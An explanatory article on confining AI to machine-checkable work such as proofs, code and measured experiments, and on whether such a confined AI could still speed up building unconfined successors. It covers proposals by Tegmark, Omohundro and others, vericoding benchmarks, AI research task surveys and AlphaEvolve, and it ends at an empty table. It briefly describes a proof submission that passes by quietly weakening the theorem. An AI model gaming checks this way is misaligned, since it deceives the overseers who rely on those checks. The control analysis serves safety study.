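# AI Confined to Verifiable Software Tasks and Its Effect on AI Research

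## What it means to confine an AI to work that can be checked

Confinement to verifiable domains is a proposal from AI safety research to let a powerful AI deliver only outputs that an automatic checker can accept or reject, such as mathematical proofs, computer programs and chip designs. The operators need a working checker and a precise statement of what they asked for, but they do not have to understand the AI or believe anything it tells them. Supporters hope to gain much of the benefit of advanced AI, from secure software to new algorithms, while keeping the AI away from the open-ended actions they fear.

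One objection to confining an AI to checkable work is that machine learning research itself consists largely of writing code and running measured experiments. The confined AI could therefore help build a stronger AI that would not be under the same limits. The strength of this objection depends on what training a model involves and what a checker can establish.

### How developers train a model

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers write a comparatively short program, the training code, that defines the network and the rule for adjusting its weights, rather than choosing the weights themselves. They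 feed the program data, mostly text, and run it on chips built for bulk arithmetic, usually GPUs (graphics processing units). The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network predicts the data.

For a language model the usual loss over a text of N tokens is

L(w) = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_w(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where w stands for all the weights and p_w for the probability that the network gives to the token that really came next. A network that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum at that point; one that gives it 0.9 adds only 0.11. After each batch of text the training code computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves every weight a small step the other way: w ← w − η∇L(w), with η for the size of the step. Developers repeat this until the loss stops falling or the money runs out.

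In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, credit the power of neural networks to gradient-based training. Because the loss changes smoothly with the weights, training can follow a gradient at every step to reduce it. A search for the best ordinary program has no gradient to follow and must search through an exponentially large set of separate candidates. The drawback of training a neural network is that it produces a mass of numbers that no one wrote or can understand.

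Automatic checks work much better on a model's training code than on its weights. The training code is a normal program, so engineers can test it, prove things about it, and read off the loss at the end of training. Nobody has a precise statement of how the weights ought to behave in every conversation, so an automatic checker has nothing to check them against.

### An untrusted author and a small checker

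Confining an AI to work that can be checked is useful because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, so finding a proof can be extremely hard. The search is much smaller if a prover can look for parts of the proof separately. With two symbols to choose from, there are about a trillion strings of length 40, but only about two million candidates in total for two halves of length 20. Checking a finished proof is quick either way. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for MetaMath, a language for formal proofs, that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Anyone who trusts the checker can accept a proof that passes it without trusting whoever wrote the proof.

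Language models are well suited to the role of untrusted author. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes them as tireless but fallible sources of candidate proofs. Alastair Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, spent a dozen years on formal methods (the mathematical verification of software), then largely gave them up for random testing because proofs took too much labour. The correctness proofs for the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C code, run to about 165,000 lines. Donaldson thinks the frontier models of late 2025 changed whether proofs are worth the labour. A model's invented steps can waste time and computing power, but they cannot get a false proof accepted as long as the checker works correctly.

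The checker judges an output against a specification, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy. The specification must therefore be trusted along with the checker's small core, because, as Donaldson stresses, a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification itself. Such mistakes are common. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 short, textbook-style programming problems that people had written with care, with specifications in Lean, a widely used language for machine-checked proofs. The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

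A submission can also pass by changing the statement it is supposed to prove. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes one that redefines "is the greatest element" as "is an element". The theorem looks unchanged and Lean compiles it, but the proof no longer has to show that the element is the greatest, which is the hard part. Careful checkers therefore compare the statement with the original, forbid new axioms and screen for such tricks. Software verification also relies on translators and compilers, which have bugs. Donaldson's group found errors in commercial tools that chip designers use to confirm that a hardware design matches its source, including some that could let a tool "prove" something false. The vendors have fixed them. These problems don't defeat the scheme, but an operator has to trust rather more than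 300 lines of code.

### Three grades of verifiability

Some accepted outputs carry more assurance than others. A routine that sorts a list of numbers, for example, is *proof-checked* when a proof checker has confirmed that it meets its specification for all inputs, including those nobody will ever try. The specification must require that the output is in ascending order and that it contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, a routine that always returns an empty list would be provably correct.

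The same routine is merely *test-checked* if someone has only run it on particular lists and compared the results with the right answers. A faulty routine that drops repeated numbers would pass tests on the lists 3, 1, 2 and 9, 7, 8, 4, because neither list contains a repeat. Donaldson repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. Most software has no better assurance than testing.

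A training script usually gets an even weaker check. An engineer changes the rule for the step size, runs the script for an hour and measures the loss on text that the network did not see in training. The loss might fall from 2.31 to 2.28. The changed script is then *metric-scored*, meaning that an experiment has given it a number. There is no right answer to compare that number with, so the script can only be judged better or worse than another, and a gap of 0.03 may come from the random starting weights. The score also doesn't measure anything else the network has learned to do.

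How much a confinement scheme restricts an AI depends largely on which of these grades it allows. A rule that allows only proof-checked outputs excludes most everyday engineering. A scheme that also allows test-checked and metric-scored work covers a good part of what AI researchers do each day.

### The proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has three stages. First, AI discovers the algorithms and knowledge that people want. Second, AI writes these up as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy its specification. Proof-carrying code comes from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. Third, a global industry standard would allow powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code. Humans keep control of the specifications, with AI help, and Tegmark and Omohundro write that "AI is allowed to write the code and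 proof, but not the proof-checker".

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most deployed systems will not be neural networks, because language models are too messy inside to verify. Neural networks would learn how to do a task, and verified programs would then carry it out, with no loss of performance once a good algorithm is known. An AI could write down what it has learned as code, or other tools could analyze the trained network and extract its algorithm. They admit that the first method may need an AI that already matches humans in every area, and some researchers think safety methods that arrive only then would be too late.

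*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general framework. Its co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a numerical bound on the risk that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the world model has to cover roads, weather and other drivers.

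The world model is the hardest part to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case where the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved safe over n steps under that model is then actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%. Pure software mostly avoids this problem. When an AI translates a program from C into Rust, the world model shrinks to some conditions on the inputs and a list of what an attacker can do, and the specification is mainly that both programs behave alike. Proofs require no world model. Verifiable domains therefore look like the natural place to use a powerful AI that nobody trusts. But a guarantee about a program's inputs and outputs does not cover what people go on to do with the program.

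The same authors describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. Its developers train it only on mathematics and computer science, so it learns little about the outside world and never learns to talk with people about anything else, which limits its scope for seeking power. They want such an agent to do the expert labour that verification now requires. They distinguish their framework, which lets output through only if it is formally verified, from older "boxing" schemes, which narrow the channel between an AI and the world, in the extreme case to a one-bit answer. Because computer science includes machine learning, though, the agent would know a good deal about how to build other AIs.

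Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, standard test suites are level 2, automated attempts to break the system are in the middle, and formal proof is level 9. They consider only the guarantees from levels 8 and above to be strong.

### Vericoding and how well it works

Tegmark has since put the idea in a more practical form called vericoding, in which a person writes a formal specification and the AI writes both the code and a proof that the code meets it. In "vibe coding", by contrast, a person describes a program in plain English and accepts what the AI writes. In the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed deploying verified software written by the most powerful networks instead of deploying the networks themselves. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger fraction of their knowledge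 as code. If that is right, the approach works best with very capable networks, which someone first has to train.

The figures in the talk came from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark. They assembled 12,504 formal specifications in three languages: Dafny, which has a largely automatic verifier; Verus, a similar tool for Rust; and Lean, which needs an explicit proof. They gave the usable specifications to nine off-the-shelf language models. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The well-known success rates count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, and the best single model did noticeably worse.

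| Language | Solved by any of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus/Rust | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

On the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct, success rose from 68% to 96% in a little over a year, but the 68% was for one model and the 96% was for several models combined. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from their source.

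The 2025 rates are now out of date, especially the Lean figure. Agents that can reason, run Lean and revise do far better. The 2025 benchmark included CLEVER's 161 problems, and the nine models together solved 8.1% of them. Less than a year later, Sosso and colleagues tested coding agents on CLEVER, and the best produced verified implementations for 92.3% of the problems whose specifications were sound. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports 24.6% for the best model in a rerun on part of the Lean benchmark, but this understates progress because the models' step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

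In the newest result, the AI had to write only the proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,007 competition problems that came with the code and the specification. In the benchmark's own tests, reported in May 2026, the best model proved 13.95% of the programs correct at the first attempt, using Verus. In October Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 of the resulting theorems in Lean, in about 35 hours and at a median cost of $1.20 each. The comparison is loose, because the agent could test drafts without limit and submit up to 40 times. Even so, Lean accepted 944 of the proofs on the first submission. Serbanuta and colleagues work at Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier.

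Whole projects are harder than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-file repositories, with 90 minutes for each. The strongest agent, GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 repositories. It tended to get stuck where many proofs depended on one shared insight about the whole program. Lwin reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, completed a connected proof of about 28,600 lines on a classic question in logic, with some strategic guidance from a human operator. As proofs become this easy to produce, the scarce skill becomes writing the right specification, which Tegmark and Omohundro leave to humans.

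### The dangers the proposals should shut out

Tegmark and Omohundro focus most on misuse. In their leading example, borrowed from the Center for AI Safety, a terrorist group has an AI design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it, spreads it with drones and sends out propaganda through bots. Their scheme would block the plot at every stage, because the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety. In an earlier talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) listed hacked nuclear codes and a designer pandemic among the harms that should become impossible. The other main concern is loss of control. On this view, someone who wants an AI that never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons should write those demands into the specification and run no version without a proof that it meets them.

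Most of these dangers come from what the AI does itself or from what people do with its direct outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro also address later AI systems. They list GPUs and the factories that make them among the things to lock down, and they note that controlling this sector could slow the advance of the most capable systems. But that protection comes from the hardware standard, which does not exist, so a company that confined its own AI to checked code now would not get it.

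### The objection in four steps

The objection to confinement grants that the checker works perfectly and that the AI never cheats. It then runs as follows.

1. AI research consists largely of code and measured experiments.
2. Confinement to verifiable domains admits exactly such work.
3. So a confined AI can speed up AI research.
4. People use the results to train models that they do not confine.

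If all four hold, confinement contains the present AI and speeds up the development of a successor model, which developers train with the present AI's help. If that successor then helps build the one after it, and so on, the result is recursive self-improvement.

Each step can fail separately. The claim about AI research fails if the hard part of the work is choosing what to try, because no automatic score exists for that choice. Few researchers would deny that code and experiments take up much of their day, but the time a task takes is a poor guide to how much depends on it.

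Step 2 depends on which tasks the operators allow. A rule that allowed only work with a checkable proof would exclude the training script with its loss of 2.28, but not everything useful to AI developers. For example, Donaldson's current project, Keystone, uses AI to build provably correct software for running language models, with funding from the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research agency. This software suits a proof checker unusually well because a language model computes the next token as an exact mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Operators could also ban all work on AI, including work the checker would accept, if they can identify it.

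Even where a confined AI is allowed to do the work, AI research automation (any use of AI that speeds up the making of more capable AI) may have little effect, because an AI can write an experiment in minutes and then wait days for the chips to run it. The size of the speedup also matters. The case for confinement hardly changes if a confined AI makes research 5% faster, but a tenfold speedup may defeat the purpose.

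The last step depends on what people decide. A laboratory might keep the successor under the same confinement, or a government might require it to. But competition creates pressure to lift the confinement, since an unconfined model can do more kinds of paid work, and rivals that adopt the published methods have not promised to confine their models.

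## Which steps of AI research can be checked

The objection to confinement starts from the claim that AI researchers spend most of their working time on code and measured experiments. Testing this claim requires listing the tasks in AI research and asking whether a machine could accept or reject the result of each. Good data are scarce because the field is young and changes every few months, but a workshop report, a set of interviews, a long task list and some figures that companies have published about themselves agree better than one might expect.

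### Scientists and engineers

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) came out of a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. It describes the two jobs that drive research at most leading AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and benchmarks, interpret unexpected results, choose among ideas and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, make programs faster, and build datasets and simulated environments for training. In practice the two jobs overlap.

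Nearly everything on the engineers' list produces something a computer can run, so a team can check whether a program crashes or time it to measure a speedup. A team can also score a dataset by training a small model on it and measuring how well the model does, though no test can establish that a collection of text is good. Most items on the scientists' list have no such check. A team that picks the worse of two research ideas may never find out, because nobody tries the other one. Benchmarks are a special case because they are scoring scripts, so whoever designs one is building a checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would not let the AI build the checker for proofs.

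The same split appeared two years earlier in *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which reports interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than hypotheses or analysis. Debugging looked promising partly because fixes are easy to verify, which makes even an unreliable assistant useful. The same reasoning supports pairing an untrusted prover with a trusted checker.

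The interviews also show that the time spent on a research step can be a misleading measure of its importance. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a summary of the same study, describes forming hypotheses as fast and implementing them as slow, though a project needs both. Owen's participants spent relatively little time on high-level planning, but they thought a project's productivity depended on it.

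They disagreed about the pace. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-English description. Judging by how they said they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The optimists were right about what agents would be able to do, and it happened before the five years were up. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, the machine learning researcher Raffel (2026) described giving a cheap Google model, Gemini Flash 3 preview, a basic description of some experiments and a few pointers to documentation. The model wrote the scripts, debugged them and launched the jobs in fifteen minutes, for less than a dollar. Raffel estimated that the work would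 have taken a day or two by hand. Raffel had heard that models were weaker at coming up with ideas, but suspected that this might soon change.

The two accounts appear to conflict on one task, analyzing results. Toner and colleagues treat it as mainly work for engineers, while Owen's participants thought it one of the hardest tasks to automate. But analyzing results covers two activities. Computing an average or drawing a loss curve is programming, and a test can catch mistakes in it. Working out why the curve bends is interpretation, which Toner and colleagues assign to scientists when the results are unexpected.

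### Sixty tasks and how far AI does them

The most detailed breakdown so far is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. Economists who study automation usually work from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations, but its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to be useful here. The first task listed, for example, is to analyze problems and develop solutions that involve hardware and software. So Epoch AI compiled its own list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle.

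OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes each of the six categories in a few words. The right-hand column below adds the kind of check each category allows.

| Phase | What it covers | Check available |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | None |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | None |
| Build | Code and datasets | Tests for code, metrics for datasets |
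| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Tests and metrics |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Tests for the calculations, none for the interpretation |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | None |

Only Build and Run fall wholly inside a confined domain, and only if the domain includes tests and metrics. Communicate falls outside it, even though language models write reports easily, because no checker can accept or reject a paragraph of English. An AI under strict confinement could launch a training run and return its loss, but someone else would have to explain the result. A laboratory would lose some useful help this way. When OpenAI sorted the output of its own coding agents by Epoch AI's categories, research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026, and by August technical help and the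 monitoring of runs had also grown notably. Much of the technical help is presumably advice in plain English. High-level planning remained a very small share throughout.

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally convenient; at 2, it speeds up parts of a task that a human leads; and at 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, and at 5, it works with little or no human involvement. Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings quite subjective.

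Anthropic has since applied the same scale to itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from August 2026 showing that more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development work was at level 3 or above and 26% was at level 4. None of the work the company measured had reached level 5. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that an average can conceal a line of research in which AI already leads every task.

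In *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine core contributors to an open model for mathematics and search used a similar scale to rate how much AI does in 11 kinds of research work. The highest ratings, both level 4, went to experimentation and monitoring and to deployment engineering. Model architecture design and learning algorithm design were lowest, at level 2, and none of the nine rated either above 3. The other seven kinds of work were at level 3. These are one team's opinions of its own work, but the order is much the same as the one Owen's participants predicted.

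Learning algorithms get a low rating even though a new one can be scored by the loss of a model trained with it. That score comes only after someone has thought of the algorithm and paid for the training run, and a machine that can score an algorithm can't necessarily invent one. Toner and colleagues divide research into four levels of increasing difficulty: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy. In January 2026 they knew of several benchmarks for the first level, a few for the second and none for the other two, although researchers have since built some tests of open-ended research.

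### A new optimizer, from idea to adoption

Optimizers are a good test case because so much about them is exact. An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change of the weights. The plain rule, a step of size η against the gradient, is noisy, since each gradient comes from one batch of text. A common refinement keeps a running average m of recent gradients and steps along that:

m ← βm + (1 − β)∇L(w)
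w ← w − ηm

where β, often 0.9, sets how slowly the average forgets. Suppose a team proposes to keep only the sign of the average, so that the second line becomes w ← w − η·sign(m). Take two weights whose averages are 0.002 and 0.00001. Under the old rule the first moves 200 times as far as the second, and under the new one both move the same distance. The team hopes that weights with only a faint signal will now learn faster. Optimizers of this family exist, but the team and its measurements are invented.

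**The idea.** The team could have worked on data or architecture instead of optimizers, or tried many other optimizer rules. No automatic check can confirm that it chose well, so this step is *judgement only*.

**A theorem.** Many teams would skip this step, but the new rule is simple enough to prove something about. Take a single weight with loss w²/2 and no averaging. Each step moves the weight by η towards the minimum at zero until it is within η, and after that it keeps jumping without settling. With η = 0.01, a weight at 0.005 jumps to −0.005 and back forever. A proof checker can confirm that the weight ends up within η of the minimum whatever its starting value, so this step is *proof-checked*. The theorem is useful because it shows that the team should shrink the step size as training goes on. However, the loss of a language model is very different from w²/2, and no known theorem predicts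 which optimizer will train a language model best.

**The code.** An engineer or an AI writes the update as a short program. One test compares the program's output for three weights with values worked out by hand, and another compares the fast program with a slow, simple version on random numbers, so the step is *test-checked*. A proof could also check the code, because the formula is an exact specification, though rounding in the chip's arithmetic complicates the statement to be proved.

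**The comparison.** Next the team decides what to compare the new rule with, and which model size and step sizes to use. If it tries twenty step sizes for the new rule and keeps last year's setting for the old one, the new rule will probably win because it was tuned more, not because it is better. A script can check that both rules got the same number of trials but not whether they were the right trials, so this step is *judgement only*.

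**Small runs.** In this *metric-scored* step, the team trains a small model five times with each rule, from different random starting weights. The average loss is 2.31 for the old rule and 2.28 for the new, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across the runs for each rule. The standard error of the difference is √(0.02²/5 + 0.02²/5), or about 0.013. The gap of 0.03 is 2.4 times that, so it is probably real, though a team that tries many rules will sometimes see such a gap by luck.

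**Debugging.** One run crashes overnight, and the loss jumps when the team restarts it from its last saved state. The engineer writes a test that compares 100 uninterrupted training steps with 50 steps, a save and reload, and 50 more steps. The final weights must be identical. The test fails because the program never saved the averages in m, so they restarted from zero. After the engineer fixes this, the test passes. Debugging is *test-checked*, but only for bugs that the tests can detect. A mistake that makes the loss 0.01 worse can pass every test, and the result then looks the same as a slightly worse idea.

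**Many chips.** A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the program must split the weights and their averages across many. On a small model, the split version must match the single-GPU version up to rounding, so this step is also *test-checked*. Owen's participants were unsure how far AI would automate this kind of work, because little of the know-how appears in models' training text.

Deciding whether to commit large amounts of computing power to a project is *judgement only*. Larger runs can be very expensive, and other projects need the same chips. Pistillo and colleagues note that Epoch AI lists this decision as a separate task.

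The larger runs are *metric-scored*. The team trains three models, each ten times the size of the last. The new rule leads by 0.03 on the smallest, 0.02 on the next and 0.01 on the largest.

**Interpretation.** The lead may disappear at the next model size, or the step size may need retuning for bigger models, which would restore the lead. The three numbers are consistent with both explanations. A researcher can propose another experiment to distinguish them, but choosing that experiment and deciding when to stop are *judgement only*.

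**Adoption.** The new rule must also work with every other change planned for the next big model, most of which the team has not tested with it. If it fails halfway through the main training run, the company loses weeks of computing time. The team's leaders weigh a small gain against that risk, and this step is also *judgement only*.

| Check available | Steps | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-checked | Theorem | 1 |
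| Test-checked | Code, debugging, many chips | 3 |
| Metric-scored | Small runs, larger runs | 2 |
| Judgement only | Idea, comparison, bill, interpretation, adoption | 5 |

Six of the eleven steps allow some automatic check. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, and a different rule could easily have made the count five or seven.

Choosing the idea, one of the five judgement steps, is less certain to stay with people than it appears in the table. Confinement restricts what an AI delivers, but not where the idea comes from. A confined AI could submit update code for a rule that nobody had asked for, and the small runs would score it like any other. No checker has to approve the idea, because it arrives inside code that the team can test. People would still design the comparison, decide the spending, interpret the results and make the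 final decision.

### Work the list may miss

A list of tasks tends to leave out work that is hard to list. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, an online essay, uses the term "dark matter" for the large amount of work that fits no category when a big AI research project is broken into tasks. Toner and colleagues describe something similar as "messy" tasks, which have imprecise specifications, depend on a great deal of context, involve other people, or have no clear measure of success. They add that someone who expects slow progress can explain the present rate of automation by saying that the tasks AI has taken over so far may have been unusually easy to describe and assess. If so, the optimizer example overstates how much of the work can be checked, because its eleven steps leave out the conversations in which the team discovered that another group was about to change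 the data.

Epoch AI had this problem in mind. It split the tasks that call for research judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, more finely than the rest, because people disagree about those most. That works against the bias but can't remove it. More importantly for the argument about confinement, unlisted work lowers the checkable *share* of research without lowering the *amount* of checkable work. The optimizer still needs its code and its runs, however much discussion goes with them. Dark matter is therefore a good reason to doubt that a confined AI could speed up research tenfold, but a weak reason to think it couldn't help.

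The list may also go out of date. Denain, Kwon and Ho concede that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list drawn from human workflows would then miss what matters. Some tasks would also disappear. For example, researchers write memos to summarize their findings for colleagues, but AIs might have other ways to share what they know. The mix of tasks is already shifting. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), a study of how one model's developers worked with AI, participants judged that their own part of 33% of the recorded tasks would have been infeasible without AI.

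New workflows could reduce or increase the share of research that depends on judgement. If an AI can try ten thousand optimizers and keep the best, nobody has to choose one carefully, and some of the judgement steps shrink. Toner and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, an "expanding pie" in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make. But the grades of verifiability apply to the output, so update code is just as testable when an AI writes it as part of a process no human would have designed. Any process that improves a model also needs a way to tell whether the model has improved, which in practice is usually a metric. An unfamiliar workflow may well therefore rely on scores more heavily than the present one does.

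### How much of the work a confined AI could do

If the operators allow only proofs, a confined AI can do only one of the eleven steps, the theorem about a simple loss, which the team could have managed without. Proofs might in principle replace the tests of the update code and of its split across chips, which would raise the count to three. Measured in working hours, the present share is far smaller, probably no more than a few per cent, because AI teams write very few formal proofs. It can grow as proofs take less work, but only where someone can write an exact specification, and nobody has one for "trains a better model". So under this reading, the first step of the objection could be true and a confined AI would still play little part in most AI research.

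If tests and metrics count as verification, the confined AI can do six of the eleven steps, or seven if the idea arrives inside the code. Its share of the hours is probably larger than its share of the steps, since the checkable steps include most of the slow ones. Some of Owen's participants described their work in ways that suggested agents able to implement well-defined experiments and fix bugs might automate half of researchers' hours. That estimate left out the monitoring of training runs, which participants also found time-consuming. Company figures are higher, with AI involved in 96.5% of the *Atria Dawn* tasks for which participants gave a clear answer, but they include reports and summaries in plain English, which confinement would rule out. A fair guess is that, under this looser standard, the confined AI could cover between half and three quarters of the hours that researchers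 and engineers worked before they had AI agents. The claim that AI research is largely code and measured experiments would then be true of the hours, although people would still decide which experiments to fund and which results to build on.

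## Faster programs that give the same output

AI researchers seldom have an exact specification of what a program should do. The main exception is when they want an existing program to run faster. The old program then serves as the specification, because the new one must give the same output for every input.

Speed matters because training repeats a few operations an enormous number of times. If those operations take less time, a company gets more training from the same chips and can use the extra to train a larger successor model. The operations run as GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. (These are unrelated to operating-system kernels like seL4.) A kernel's speed also depends on the mathematical algorithm it follows, the compiler that turns it into machine instructions, the scheduler that assigns it to a machine, and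 the chip's circuits. One AI system, AlphaEvolve, has made improvements in all four of these areas and in kernels themselves.

### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini language models. The system runs a propose-and-score loop in which an AI suggests a change to a program, a computer runs and scores the result, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers. The loop then repeats four steps.

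1. Pick a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with some other good attempts as examples.
2. Put their code and scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. Get back an edit, which names a block of code and its replacement.
4. Apply the edit, run the scoring function, and store the new program with its scores.

Many copies of the loop run at once. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied most of the suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. Candidates go through small, quick tests first, so a broken or nonsensical one just gets a bad score and wastes little computing time. A promising one may get around 100 hours of computing time.

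AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from a language model to improve functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can rewrite hundreds of lines. When Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, each removal made the results worse. Using only a small language model also made them worse, which suggests that improving Gemini would improve AlphaEvolve.

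AlphaEvolve cannot work on tasks that require manual experiments, because no program can score them. This limits it to roughly the tasks that a confinement scheme based on tests and metrics would allow. Within that limit, Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

### Five layers and their specifications

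Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. The standard way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Other methods use fewer than 49, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, which is the main reason to want such a method.

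The specification for such an algorithm is that its result equals AB for all matrices A and B. Each entry of the result is a sum of products of one entry of A and one entry of B, so a checker can expand the formulas and compare 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. If they all match, the algorithm is correct for every A and B, so it counts as proof-checked. AlphaEvolve's evaluator also rounds the method's numbers to whole or half integers, because an approximately correct method doesn't meet the specification. But this famous result did little for AI training. It saves one multiplication in 49, about 2%, each time the method is applied, and each complex multiplication requires several ordinary ones.

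The gain for Gemini came from a kernel that uses the usual algorithm. Large matrices don't fit in a chip's fastest memory, so a kernel cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the memory and the surrounding operations. Engineers used to either repeat the search for good sizes whenever the shapes changed or write a general rule by hand. AlphaEvolve wrote such a rule by timing candidates on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. It used matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users, with half held back to test whether the rule generalized. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' version, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The work took days instead of months, or instead of weeks according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

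The AI could change only the kernel's tile sizes, which affect the order of the work but not the mathematical operation. A bad choice could make the kernel slow but never wrong, a property engineers call correctness by construction. The AI's choices could therefore be judged by timing the kernel, without checking that it was still correct.

A compiler's specification is that the machine instructions behave exactly as the source program does. AlphaEvolve edited code that Google's compiler had already optimized for FlashAttention, a standard kernel for the operation by which a language model relates tokens to one another. Its edits made the kernel 32% faster and the surrounding code 15% faster. Every candidate had to match the original on random inputs, so the candidates were test-checked. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Under a confinement scheme,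 a proof checker would ideally do this step.

A scheduler assigns jobs to machines. Google's scheduler, Borg, first rules out machines that can't run a job and then ranks the rest. AlphaEvolve changed only the ranking, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that was unable to run it. The rule it found is one line:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal. A job scores −3 if it would take half of each, and about −4.5 if it would take 90% of the processors and 30% of the memory. The rule therefore avoids leaving machines with plenty of free memory and no free processors. Google scored candidates in a simulator, which makes the rule metric-scored, and then measured the result across its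 machines, where the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for similar qualities in programs that AI writes.

Circuits have the clearest specification, because a changed circuit must give the same output bits as the original for every combination of input bits. Design tools can often prove that it does, although Donaldson's group has found bugs in such tools. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. Google's later design tools found the same saving independently, so AlphaEvolve only found it earlier.

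| Layer | Specification | Check | AlphaEvolve's result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
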